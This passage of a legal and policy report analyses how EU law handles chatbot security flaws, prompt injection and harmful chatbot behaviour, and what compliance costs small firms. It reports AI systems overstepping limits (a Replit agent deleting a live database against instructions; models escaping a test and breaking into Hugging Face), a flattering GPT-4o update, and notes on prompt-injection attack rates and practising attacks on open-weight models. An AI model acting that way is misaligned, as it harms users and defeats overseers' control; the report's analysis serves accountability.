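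*Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (Ludvigsen, 2025) is much stricter than the standards. Ludvigsen, a law lecturer at Durham University, starts from principles that security engineers generally accept, such as not relying on secrecy and understanding every component of a system. In his view, language models violate these principles because they give wrong answers and their workings are opaque. He concludes that they cannot satisfy the security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, NIS2 or the AI Act. He prefers systems that follow explicit rules, or additional systems around the model, and in some situations no language model.

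His most convincing point is that even accuracy near 99% is not enough in a system that handles thousands of queries a second. The calculation for an attack that works once in 200 tries supports this, because a small failure rate can produce many failures.

The paper has limited relevance to chatbots, though, because it covers language models that help to write or run security systems and contains no tests. Its evidence on programming comes from studies of GitHub Copilot published in 2022 and 2023, which are of little use for judging current models. Kurakin and colleagues report that Gemini 4 Argon, for example, scored 87.4% on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Ludvigsen also describes the use of language models in deployed security as theoretical, but OpenAI now uses one to search for weaknesses in other models.

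Ludvigsen's legal argument is also limited, because it applies only to chatbots whose security depends on the model alone. He reads the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements as demanding a precision that language models lack. But those requirements apply to the whole product and depend on its risks, as does the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities. A product can contain an unreliable component if other parts keep its errors from doing damage, as the output filter did in the test with 15,000 attacks. Ludvigsen himself suggests a similar approach, surrounding the model with other systems.

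### From laboratory rates to real attacks

Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating their success rates as measures of security in real use. Their participants could see the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A criminal who plants a sentence in a product review usually has neither advantage. The researchers therefore call their figures an upper bound for attacks that have a single turn to succeed. Real attackers may send another message after seeing the first response, which the competition did not cover. They may also have more to gain than the participants, who competed for a share of $40,000 in prizes.

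Repeated attempts are also easier in a laboratory than against a vendor's live service, where 300 attempts may trigger an alarm, especially if the vendor follows the NCSC's advice to log failed tool requests. But an attacker can download an open-weight model and practise on it unobserved, then use only the text that worked against a shop whose chatbot runs on the same model.

The biggest unknown is how often chatbots read planted instructions. In the example of a million daily uses, the same flaw caused either 5,000 successful attacks a day or five, depending only on that rate. Tests cannot measure this rate because the researchers plant the instructions themselves. Vendors could estimate it from their logs, and reports under the Cyber Resilience Act may eventually reveal some of the successful attacks. Those reports will miss attacks that nobody notices, and the competition's participants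 had to conceal their attacks as part of the task.

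## Harmful chatbot behaviour that no attacker caused

Chatbots also do harm when nobody attacks them. They may accuse an innocent man of murder, encourage a user's delusions or produce a sexualised picture of a real person on request. European law often lets the people harmed claim a correction or compensation, but the chatbot's maker rarely has to tell an authority what went wrong.

### Why no security report is due

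The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to report exploited flaws applies only when there is a malicious actor, so it does not apply to a chatbot that simply gets something wrong. It is less clear whether the duty to fix flaws applies, because that duty does not depend on malice. Read literally, the broad definition of a cyber threat might include a customer's innocent question. But a customer who asks about a shop's returns policy is not exploiting anything in the ordinary sense, and the Act's security requirements do not cover whether a chatbot's answers are true.

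An incident under NIS2 does not require an attacker, so a power cut or an employee's mistake can qualify if it compromises data or services. But a chatbot that gives a false answer is still running, and the data behind it is unchanged. Authorities are unlikely to accept the argument that false answers compromise the "integrity" of the service, because a bank clerk who misinforms a customer might then also cause a cybersecurity incident.

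Harmful behaviour is harder to classify when a chatbot can act. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although he had told it to change nothing. He later recovered the data. No attacker was involved, but the agent destroyed data, which a false answer does not do. If such an agent were part of a product covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, its maker would have to consider whether the deletion was a severe incident, and Article 14 is worded broadly enough that it could be. Under NIS2, the deletion was an incident, but one customer's loss would not normally reach the reporting thresholds for a cloud provider. A hospital that lost its appointment records this way might have to report the incident itself.

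An agent can also damage outsiders' systems, as OpenAI's models did when they escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face. An intrusion compromises the victim's systems whoever carries it out. It is less clear whether a manufacturer must report a flaw in its product that the agent used, because the Cyber Resilience Act does not define "malicious actor" and it is doubtful whether a model can be one. A cautious manufacturer would report the flaw anyway, since a human criminal could use it too.

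### A false murder accusation in Norway

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record and no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. On 20 March 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) points out that the answer mixed these inventions with true details, namely his home town and his three sons.

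There is little public evidence for Holmen's complaint. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* explains that noyb published a screenshot but not the whole conversation, in which Holmen had earlier asked about his brother. The Decoder could not reproduce the answer with ChatGPT or four other chatbots. A model's answers can vary, and OpenAI had changed its model, so this does not disprove Holmen's account, but it shows how difficult such a complaint is to check afterwards.

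OpenAI did not have to report the answer to anyone, because it was not a security incident and the AI Act's reporting duty for the most capable models began only in August 2025. Even today, one false biography would probably not count as a serious incident, because the European Commission's draft guidance requires infringements of fundamental rights to be large in scale. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that keeps a public monitor of AI incidents, uses a lower threshold. Its *ChatGPT Generates Defamatory Falsehoods Leading to GDPR Violations* (2025) classes the case as an incident because the output violated Holmen's rights and harmed him.

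Holmen wrote to OpenAI and received a standard reply. According to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, OpenAI attributes the answer to an earlier version of ChatGPT and has since updated its models. noyb accepts that the newer version, which can search the web, may be less likely to repeat the story. It still wants the data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, and it suggests a fine. In noyb's view, a general warning that answers may be wrong does not satisfy the GDPR's accuracy rule.

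noyb filed the complaint in Norway against OpenAI's American company, arguing that the Dublin office mainly handled sales and did not control the model. The Irish Data Protection Commission has nevertheless taken over as lead authority. On 24 November 2026, twenty months after the complaint, noyb still listed the case as pending.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

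OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the behaviour to training. During training, a model writes answers, and developers score them and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new ratings, together with other changes, weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

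The model's results on OpenAI's usual tests looked good, and most of the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly" off, but OpenAI released it anyway. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see the problem. They changed the system prompt that night, which removed much of the effect. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

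No European law obliged OpenAI to inform an authority. Nobody had exploited a flaw, and ChatGPT was available throughout with its data intact. The AI Act's ban on some manipulative systems had applied since February 2025, but it covers subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and OpenAI had not intended the flattery. If the same thing happened now, Article 55 of the AI Act would require a report only if the provider could link the update to serious harm, such as a user's hospital stay.

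OpenAI nevertheless followed much the same routine as for a security flaw. It noticed the problem, reduced it within days, removed the cause and published an account on 2 May. It also promised to let behavioural problems block future releases and to announce even small updates. All this was voluntary. OpenAI could have quietly restored the old model and published nothing without breaking the reporting rules in any of the three laws.

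Plaintiffs in a group of California cases have since alleged that ChatGPT's "heightened sycophancy", human-like manner and memory of personal details encouraged psychological dependency, according to a petition filed in the Superior Court of California (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026).

### The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death

One of those cases concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI had technology to block conversations and used it when users requested copyrighted material but not when they discussed self-harm. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced planned improvements, including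 easier access to emergency services.

OpenAI denies responsibility. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports its defence that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before using it.

If the same death occurred in Europe today, the Cyber Resilience Act would not require a report, because nobody exploited a flaw. NIS2's rules for cloud providers list death among the signs of a significant incident, but a death counts only if an event has compromised data or a service, and a conversation with a working chatbot compromises neither.

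The AI Act is more promising, because a death can be a serious incident that the provider of one of the most capable models would have to report to the AI Office. Providers that follow the Code of Practice would have ten days to do so. But the provider first judges for itself whether its model contributed. A company that believes, as OpenAI does here, that the conversations did not cause the death could conclude that it had nothing to report. Article 73 is stricter for high-risk systems, whose providers must report a death as soon as they suspect a causal link. However, a general chatbot is not necessarily high-risk, and its provider may not learn of a death until the family's lawyers contact it.

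On 3 February 2026, the California court joined the Raine case with eleven others and paused them all until a judge took over. Raine's father had opposed this. A new judge approved the plaintiffs' team of lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more private lawsuits that the lawyers expect to join the group, and separate suits by eight American states, all filed on 14 October. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety.

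Lawsuits can reveal internal documents that a company would never include in a short incident report, but they do so late, and only when someone can afford to sue and is willing to.

### Grok's sexualised images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and Grok often complied. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of images that sexualised children at 23,000 or more.

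This case comes closest of the four to a security problem because the users meant harm, but they did not have to break into anything. Vergnolle writes that Grok's makers had removed safeguards or never built them. It is hard to argue that people lack the system owner's permission to use a function the chatbot openly offers, even if the terms of use forbid what they do with it. The Cyber Resilience Act therefore fits this case badly. NIS2 does too, because the service worked as built.

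The AI Act fits this case better. Tens of thousands of intimate images are a large-scale infringement of people's rights. If Grok's model was among the most capable ones, its developer, xAI, probably had to report the incident to the AI Office under Article 55. xAI had signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, which would have given it fifteen days to report. Because the AI Act makes such reports confidential, the public cannot easily tell whether xAI sent one.

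The Digital Services Act (DSA) may have required a different kind of report. Article 18 requires a company that hosts users' content to promptly inform the police or courts if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The recitals give child sexual abuse as an example. Such a report would concern the users' crimes but would not have to explain why the chatbot complied.

X announced in January that it had blocked Grok's account from editing pictures of real people in revealing clothing, according to Briefly's *Ireland's data regulator opens investigation into X's Grok*. Two European inquiries followed. The Commission opened one under the DSA on 26 January, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). This inquiry examines whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform.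 Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that X should have sent the Commission a risk assessment before deploying Grok's functions.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) announced the second inquiry on 17 February. Under the GDPR, it is examining whether X had a lawful basis for using people's data, built data protection into the design and carried out the required impact assessment, according to JURIST's *Ireland opens investigation into X’s Grok images* (2026).

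The DSA investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Since 2 December, the AI Act has also prohibited companies from marketing AI systems that lack reasonable safeguards against such images (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). The ban does not add a duty to report failures to prevent these images.

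### How common such failures are

Famous cases are weak evidence of how often chatbots behave harmfully. A better source is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages. They rated more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sources, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

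They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. About 31% had serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading references, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated details. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly with sources.

The chatbots date from mid-2025, and their makers have since replaced the models. The broadcasters also have an interest in how chatbots use their journalism. More importantly, the study counted significant problems, not harms. A reader who gets the wrong date for an election may check it elsewhere or not care, and hardly any of the 3,000 answers could have been a serious incident under the AI Act.

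Dangerous conversations are rarer but still numerous. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people. The estimate covers what users wrote, not how often ChatGPT answered badly. If each of these people had one such conversation a week, and ChatGPT answered badly in only one in a thousand, it would still have given about 1,200 bad answers a week.

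### What other laws provide

Three other European laws cover parts of the gap. They mostly entitle people to compensation or corrections, or require large companies to assess risks in advance. The table sets out the main duties.

| Law | Pay the person harmed | Correct or remove | Report to an authority | Fix the problem for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes, if a breach of the GDPR caused the damage | Yes, for inaccurate personal data | Only security breaches involving personal data | If the authority orders it |
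| Digital Services Act | Yes, if a breach of the Act caused a user's loss | Platforms must handle complaints about illegal content | Yearly risk assessments from the largest services; suspected crimes against life or safety | The largest services must reduce serious risks |
| Product Liability Directive | Yes, for certain kinds of damage | No | No | No, but a missing safety update can make the maker liable |

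The GDPR applies to chatbots of every size, but only if their output concerns an identifiable person. It helps Holmen and the people in Grok's pictures, but not someone who follows bad medical advice. A false answer is not a security breach, so the GDPR's duty to report breaches does not apply.

Correction is also difficult in practice. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) concerns a complaint by someone else, in the Netherlands, who had asked OpenAI what personal data it used for training. OpenAI explained that its training data is not indexed by person, so it could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but could not find everything about someone. It offered to filter the person's verified data out of future training. Such filtering might not have helped Holmen, because a model can invent a crime that appears nowhere in its training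 data. The Dutch complaint took about nineteen months from filing to the signed record, while OpenAI withdrew the flattering update for everyone in less than a week.

Under the DSA, the largest platforms and search engines must assess risks every year, including risks to children, fundamental rights and mental well-being. They must also do so before adding functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August, and these duties begin four months after OpenAI is notified. After that, an update like the one in April 2025 might need a risk assessment before release, if the designation covers ordinary conversations as well as searches. These duties do not apply to a companion chatbot with two million users, however vulnerable those users are.

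The new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products without proof of fault. Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, it treats software as a product even when people only use it online, so it can cover a chatbot in a browser. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Older chatbots normally stay under the previous rules, but a substantial modification, which might include a new model, can bring them under the new ones.

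Victims can claim under the directive for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data not used professionally. A European family in the Raines' position could claim, and so could someone whose agent deleted her family photographs. Replit's customer could not, because he used his data for business. Holmen could not claim either unless the accusation had made him ill, because the directive does not cover harm to reputation or privacy alone. It also excludes purely financial losses, such as those of a customer who relied on a chatbot's wrong answer about returns.

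Claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If it refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the manufacturer can try to rebut this. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely.

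Manufacturers will probably argue that a harmful answer is information, which the directive's recitals exclude from product liability. They could cite a 2021 case about an Austrian newspaper, in which the EU's Court of Justice decided that wrong health advice did not make the printed paper a defective product. The comparison is weak, because a newspaper only carries an author's words, while a chatbot's software produces the advice. But no court has yet applied the new directive to a chatbot.

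The EU's General Product Safety Regulation comes closer to imposing a reporting duty. Since December 2024, manufacturers have had to notify authorities when a consumer product causes a death or serious harm to health. This clearly covers a talking toy but may not cover a chatbot app, because the regulation defines a product as an "item" and lawyers disagree about whether software alone is one.

### Proposals for wider reporting

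The simplest reform would be to widen the meaning of "flaw" to include harmful behaviour, as Longpre and colleagues do. The EU could then require manufacturers under the Cyber Resilience Act to accept reports of such behaviour, investigate them and publish what they fixed, so someone in Holmen's position would receive more than a standard reply.

But the Cyber Resilience Act has the narrower purpose of protecting products against interference. CSIRT staff know how to trace an intrusion but don't know how to judge whether a chatbot deepened someone's depression. A wider definition would also miss browser-only chatbots. These objections are convincing against sending behavioural failures to CSIRTs, but less so against making companies accept complaints, since a company can use one contact address for both kinds of report.

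A second reform would extend the AI Act's duty to report incidents to all chatbot providers. A small company that builds a companion chatbot on a rented model usually has no such duty unless its system is high-risk. The model's developer may have one under Article 55, but might never hear of a death that involved the small company's app. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public. Reports from families would help because families often know about the harm before the company does.

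A fair objection is that the trigger for reporting would be vague. In Raine's case the two sides disagree about causation even though both have read the conversations, and a small company has fewer experts to decide such questions. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by limiting the duty to deaths and serious injuries, requiring a report on reasonable suspicion, and stating that filing one is not an admission of fault. A furniture shop with a chatbot would then almost never have to report.

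The broadest reporting rules also cover near misses. European aviation law requires pilots, engineers and others to report events that could have endangered an aircraft, and protects them from most blame when they report, so that authorities can learn from these events before anyone dies. The flattering GPT-4o update would have been a good candidate for such a report. NIS2 already allows voluntary reports of near misses, but only those that concern security.

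A duty to report every failure would be difficult to apply because of the number of reports. If a chatbot answered a million news questions a day and 20% of the answers had major accuracy problems, as in the EBU study, its provider would have to file 200,000 reports daily. Providers would also have to read more private conversations to find the failures.

Most of this could be avoided with a narrower trigger, under which providers would report whenever they withdraw a model or restrict a function because of harmful behaviour. OpenAI would have sent one report in April 2025 and X one in January 2026. A company might delay a withdrawal to avoid reporting it, so authorities would need some way to check. For common problems, totals are more useful than individual reports. From July 2027, a California law on companion chatbots will require operators to report each year how often they referred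 users to crisis services.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs more rules before it enforces those it has. This argument is strong for Grok, because the DSA already required X to assess the risks and the Commission has not yet reached a decision. It is weaker for the GPT-4o update, because no reporting duty existed to enforce.

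## What surveys and cost estimates show about small businesses

A small business's duties depend mainly on whether it uses a chatbot or sells one. Suppose a hotel with 12 staff rents a chatbot from a software vendor to answer guests' questions and take booking requests on its website. Suppose also that a developer with five staff sells a phone app with a chatbot that answers questions about the user's email. The app sends each question, along with the relevant messages, to a model that the developer rents from a large AI company. Neither chatbot is high-risk under the AI Act.

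### A hotel and an app developer

| Law | Hotel with 12 staff | Developer with five staff |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Nothing, because it markets no product | A manufacturer's duties for the app and its own server software: reporting now, the rest from 11 December 2027 |
| NIS2 | Nothing, because the directive does not list hotels | Nothing directly, because the company is too small |
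| AI Act | Measures for staff's AI literacy | The same, plus making clear to users that they are dealing with a machine and, with exceptions, marking generated text in a machine-readable way |
| GDPR | A contract with the vendor about guests' data; a report of a personal data breach within 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely | The same for its users' data and its contract with the model company |

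The hotel has very few obligations to the authorities and is more likely to face complaints from its guests. If the chatbot promises free cancellation that the hotel does not offer, the hotel may have to honour the promise, much as Air Canada had to compensate its passenger. The hotel's best protection is to limit what the chatbot can do, for example by letting it pass on booking requests but not open existing bookings.

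If the hotel published a chatbot app under its own name, it would probably have the same duties as the developer, even if an agency built the app.

The developer is in a harder position. The rented model is probably not part of its product, but the developer still has to protect users against instructions planted in the emails the model reads. The developer cannot inspect the model's training or retrain the model, and may not even know when the model company has changed it.

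### Securing an app around someone else's model

The Act does not require the developer to repair the model. In its March draft, the European Commission explained that manufacturers need not control outside systems but must protect the product against the risks those systems create. In one example, an intruder gets into the systems behind a product and sends it malicious commands. The manufacturer can respond by making the product check that commands are genuine and raise an alert when something abnormal happens. The product must also stay secure if a remote service fails.

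The email app should therefore treat every answer from the model as if an attacker might have written it. It can refuse to load outside links and ask the user to confirm each message before sending it. If the filter that checks answers stops working, the app should stop answering.

The Act requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence on the components inside their products. The manufacturer works out what the product needs from a component and verifies that the component provides it. According to the draft, evidence can include technical specifications, security documents and the manufacturer's own tests. A guide from Sorena adds looking for a CE mark and checking the component's update history and vulnerability databases. The developer should do much the same for a rented model. SCHUTZWERK says the effort should be proportionate to the risk.

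The developer can learn little about a rented model from some of these checks. A hosted model normally has no CE mark because it is not a product, and vulnerability databases contain few model flaws. The developer therefore has to rely more on its own tests, which can be expensive. If an attack works once in 200 tries, showing that a fix has made it ten times rarer may take about 6,000 tries, as calculated earlier. At two cents a try, testing one such attack costs €120 and testing 100 costs €12,000. A control in ordinary code, such as a block on outside links, is much cheaper to test.

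If the developer cannot reduce a risk enough, it may have to change the product. Orrick reports that this can include removing a function or narrowing the product's intended purpose. For example, the developer might have to remove a feature that answers emails automatically.

### What to ask of the model company

Addleshaw Goddard advises manufacturers to review their supplier contracts to make sure they will receive the vulnerability information and support they need. A developer that rents a model should look for:

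- prompt notice when attackers exploit a flaw that could affect its app;
- notice before the model changes, or the option to stay on a fixed version;
- a channel for reporting flaws, with a commitment to answer;
- access to the records it needs to investigate an attack.

The law guarantees only some of this. Article 53 of the AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to give developers who build on them documentation of the models' capabilities and limitations. This helps with the risk assessment, but Article 53 does not require the companies to warn developers about each new attack. The GDPR requires the model company to tell the developer about data breaches, but not about a flaw that has not yet exposed any personal data.

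A five-person company can rarely negotiate a large vendor's standard terms, so it should compare vendors' terms before choosing a model. If the model company does not tell the developer about an attack, that alone does not make the developer miss its 24-hour deadline, but the developer's users remain exposed.

The developer should also report flaws to the model company, even though the duty to report upstream may not cover a rented model.

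Model retirement is a more predictable problem. In 2025, Anthropic promised in its developer documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. The developer normally has to support its app for at least five years, so it will probably have to switch models several times.

A developer can prepare to switch models by keeping model-specific code in one place and maintaining a set of attacks for testing any replacement. Switching may not remove a flaw, because many attacks work on models from different companies. The developer must check whether the new model makes the app a substantially modified product. Even if it does, Orrick reports that the manufacturer need not repeat tests or rewrite documents for aspects the change does not affect.

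The developer could instead run an open-weight model on rented machines, keep the same version for years, and retrain it if necessary. But the model would become part of the product, and the developer would have to handle its flaws without a model company's help. For a team of five, renting access to a model company's model is usually more realistic.

### What relief small firms get

The size limits in NIS2 exempt most small firms entirely. The Cyber Resilience Act has no such general exemption, only a few concessions.

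The best-known exemption is in Article 64(10), which spares micro and small enterprises (those below the medium size used in NIS2) from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline for an early warning. Because of a drafting error, the original text exempted them only from fines under paragraphs 3 to 9 of Article 64, but the fines for breaching the reporting article are in paragraph 2, according to the European Union's *Article 64 Penalties* (2024). The European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) extended the exemption to paragraph 2 in July 2025.

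The exemption does not remove the developer's duty to send the early warning, and it does not cover the fuller notification due within 72 hours. It may not apply if a large group owns the developer. Recital 5 of the Act, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), confirms that linked companies count toward a developer's size, as they do under NIS2.

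Article 64 also requires authorities to consider a company's size, including whether it is a start-up, when they set other fines, but the maximum stays the same. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for a small or medium-sized company is the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover. If the developer had a turnover of €600,000, the fine for breaching the transparency rules would be at most 3% of that, or €18,000. The Cyber Resilience Act uses the higher of the two, which gives a maximum of €15 million. An authority could hardly justify such a fine as proportionate, but the figure may still frighten a small company.

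Other concessions reduce paperwork:

- Article 33 lets micro and small enterprises use a simplified form for their technical documentation, although they must still supply every required element.
- An ordinary chatbot app does not need an outside assessor, because its manufacturer may assess it.
- Similar products can share one risk assessment and one set of documents if their differences do not affect security. The developer could use the same file for versions with different colours or languages, but a version that can make payments would need its own analysis.
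- Older designs do not always need rebuilding. Orrick reports that manufacturers may rely on existing security measures if the risk assessment shows that they are adequate.

The European Commission paid particular attention to small firms in its July 2026 guidance. Its 67 examples should save the developer some legal fees, but the guidance is 84 pages long.

Standards would help more, because they turn general requirements into specific steps. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the standards for secure development and vulnerability handling were due by 31 October 2026, and some others are not due until 30 October 2027, six weeks before the Act fully applies. Unlike a large manufacturer, a five-person company can't send employees to the committees that write the standards, so it has to wait for the result.

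### How many firms know about the Act

The most widely quoted figure on readiness comes from *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness* (Lawson, 2026), a report by the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. In an online survey in January 2026, 66% of 843 respondents were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with the Act, up from 62% a year earlier. The 66% covers all respondents, not just those who make products.

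The survey did not sample European businesses at random. The Linux Foundation recruited respondents from its subscribers, partner communities and social media. Respondents had to know what open-source software was, which would probably have excluded a typical hotel owner. Nearly half worked in information technology, and fewer than half were based in Europe. The margin of error of 3.4 percentage points therefore does not apply to businesses outside the groups surveyed.

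Among small and medium-sized European firms, 51% were unfamiliar with the Act, compared with 62% of European respondents overall, so the results do not show that small firms know less than large ones. The 51% figure is based on only 96 responses and could easily be off by ten points in either direction, even if the sample were random.

Many respondents who knew about the Act were still not ready for it. Of the 404 who knew something about it, 41% had not determined whether it applied to their organisation. Among manufacturers, 41% expected to comply by December 2027 and 39% did not know when they would. Only 32% produced a software bill of materials, which lists a product's software components, for all their products. This is one of the easier documents for a chatbot's maker to produce, because free tools can generate most of it.

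cyberresilienceact.eu reports that ENISA's work on small firms in summer 2026 identified a different problem: more firms knew about the Act than were able to comply with it. It gives no figures. Both findings could be true, since the Linux Foundation and ENISA may have reached different companies.

The survey's sponsors also have an interest in the subject. The Linux Foundation's *The CRA Readiness Reality* (2026) names the Open Source Security Foundation and the companies Balena, Ericsson and Revanite as partners. Lawson recommends that manufacturers invest more in the open-source projects they use, which would benefit the Linux Foundation. This interest may have influenced the choice of questions, though it does not make the answers wrong. The published results contain no figures on chatbots or rented models.

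### One small manufacturer's attempt

*Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) is a case study of how Clone Systems, a small security company in Cyprus, prepared one of its products for the Act. The product monitors customers' computers for attacks and uses a language model to select responses. It is not a chatbot in the usual sense, and the model runs locally instead of on a model company's servers.

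Six engineers began the work in October 2025. They defined the product's boundaries, listed its parts, ran security scanners, identified 30 risks and linked them to 65 safeguards. The company had often already taken the right security measures but had not approved a written policy or filed the evidence. The language model added a good deal of work. AI and autonomous operation accounted for only four of the 30 risks but needed 14 safeguards, as many as any other area. The evidence for those safeguards included records of human approval and a test of the switch that turns the model off.

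The engineers also practised reporting an exploited vulnerability, using an invented case. They finished well within 24 hours but discovered that only one person had an account on the reporting platform, nobody had written a message for customers and it was unclear who had to give legal approval. They fixed all three problems within a week. Any small developer could copy this exercise in an afternoon. It was easier than reporting a real prompt injection attack, though, because the engineers started with a known flaw in a listed component and did not have to work out from conversations whether anyone had exploited it.

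The study is useful as a list of tasks but not as proof of compliance. No outside assessor checked the result, and the declaration of conformity was still unfinished. Clone Systems also helped develop the software used to organise the work, with EU funding. The paper does not calculate what the project cost, and the project team of six was larger than the email app developer's entire staff.

Koutidis and colleagues may also be too optimistic in assuming that Clone Systems can assess its own security monitoring system. Such systems are "important" products under the Act, so Article 32 requires their manufacturers to involve an outside body unless they fully apply a suitable standard or certification scheme. The maker of the email app avoids the expense of an outside assessment, but a small company that makes a talking toy may have to pay for one.

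Koutidis and colleagues attribute evidence of low awareness among small manufacturers to ENISA. However, they cite a 2024 conference paper by Szedlak, Reinemann and Hatzelmann, so this evidence should not count as a separate official finding.

### What compliance might cost

The Commission published its main estimate with its proposal for the Act in September 2022. It expected compliance to cost up to about €29 billion in total for products with a turnover of €1,485 billion, or roughly 2% of turnover, and companies to save about €180–290 billion a year through fewer security incidents. These figures are weak evidence about chatbots because they cover all kinds of digital products and were published two months before ChatGPT was released. The 2% is also an average, so it doesn't show how much of the cost falls on small firms.

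Much of the work takes as long at a small company as at a large one. If the documents, tests and updates for one app take 40 working days a year and each employee works 220 days, they take up 3.6% of staff time at a company with five employees and 0.04% at one with 500. The 40 days are an assumption, but the smaller company's share would be 100 times larger whatever the number.

Lawson asked manufacturers how compliance would affect their prices. Those that had decided expected an average increase of 4%. Of the small and medium-sized manufacturers, 47% planned some increase, compared with 40% overall, and 11% expected to raise prices by more than 15%. But only 54 of these manufacturers answered, so the 11% is about six companies. The answers are also forecasts, mostly from firms that had not yet done the compliance work.

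The report cites an average cost of $258,000 per release, across organisations of all sizes, for maintaining private copies of open-source components. For those with fewer than 250 staff, the figure is $7,350, based on 147 hours of work at $50 an hour. Both figures come from a separate 2025 survey and measure the cost of a practice that companies can avoid, not the cost of complying with the Act.

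Handling vulnerability reports may become more expensive. Lawson reports that the number of published vulnerabilities in about 14,000 open-source projects was 394% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. AI tools that find more flaws probably account for part of the increase, and some of the reports may be false alarms. The developer still has to check which of them affect its app.

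The Commission has promised to cut companies' administrative costs by 25%, and by 35% for small and medium-sized firms, according to one of its proposals. These are targets for EU rules in general, not estimated savings under the Cyber Resilience Act. The planned single entry point for incident reports would mainly help companies that report the same incident under several laws, which the hotel is unlikely to do.

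### Whether the burden is excessive

Small firms have a reasonable complaint about the cost of compliance. The Commission's proposal cites Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, which argues that EU regulation burdens smaller companies proportionally more. Lawson warns that without targeted support, compliance could keep small firms out of the EU market. Developers that rent models have a further complaint, because they must protect users against flaws that only a much larger company can fix.

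One reply is that attackers can use a small supplier to reach larger targets. Recital 9 of the Act notes that even less critical products can give attackers a way into a network, from which they can move to other systems. The maker of the email app has only five staff, but if several thousand people use the app, a single flaw could expose all their mailboxes. However, the recital gives no figures on how often attackers enter through small suppliers, and neither the survey nor the case study measures how often they do so through chatbots. The argument supports basing duties on what a product can access more than it supports requiring the same paperwork for every product.

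Another reply is that large customers would demand much of this anyway. A hospital under NIS2 has to consider its suppliers' security, and recital 13 confirms that buyers may set stricter requirements than the Act does. Even if the developer were exempt from the Act, it would still have to answer hospitals' questionnaires to sell to them. One set of documents based on the Act could even save it work, although each hospital could still ask for more. This reply is weaker for an app sold only to consumers, because they do not send questionnaires.

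The Act also helps small exporters because member states cannot add their own security requirements for selling products in the areas it covers. A developer can therefore prepare for one set of rules instead of 27.

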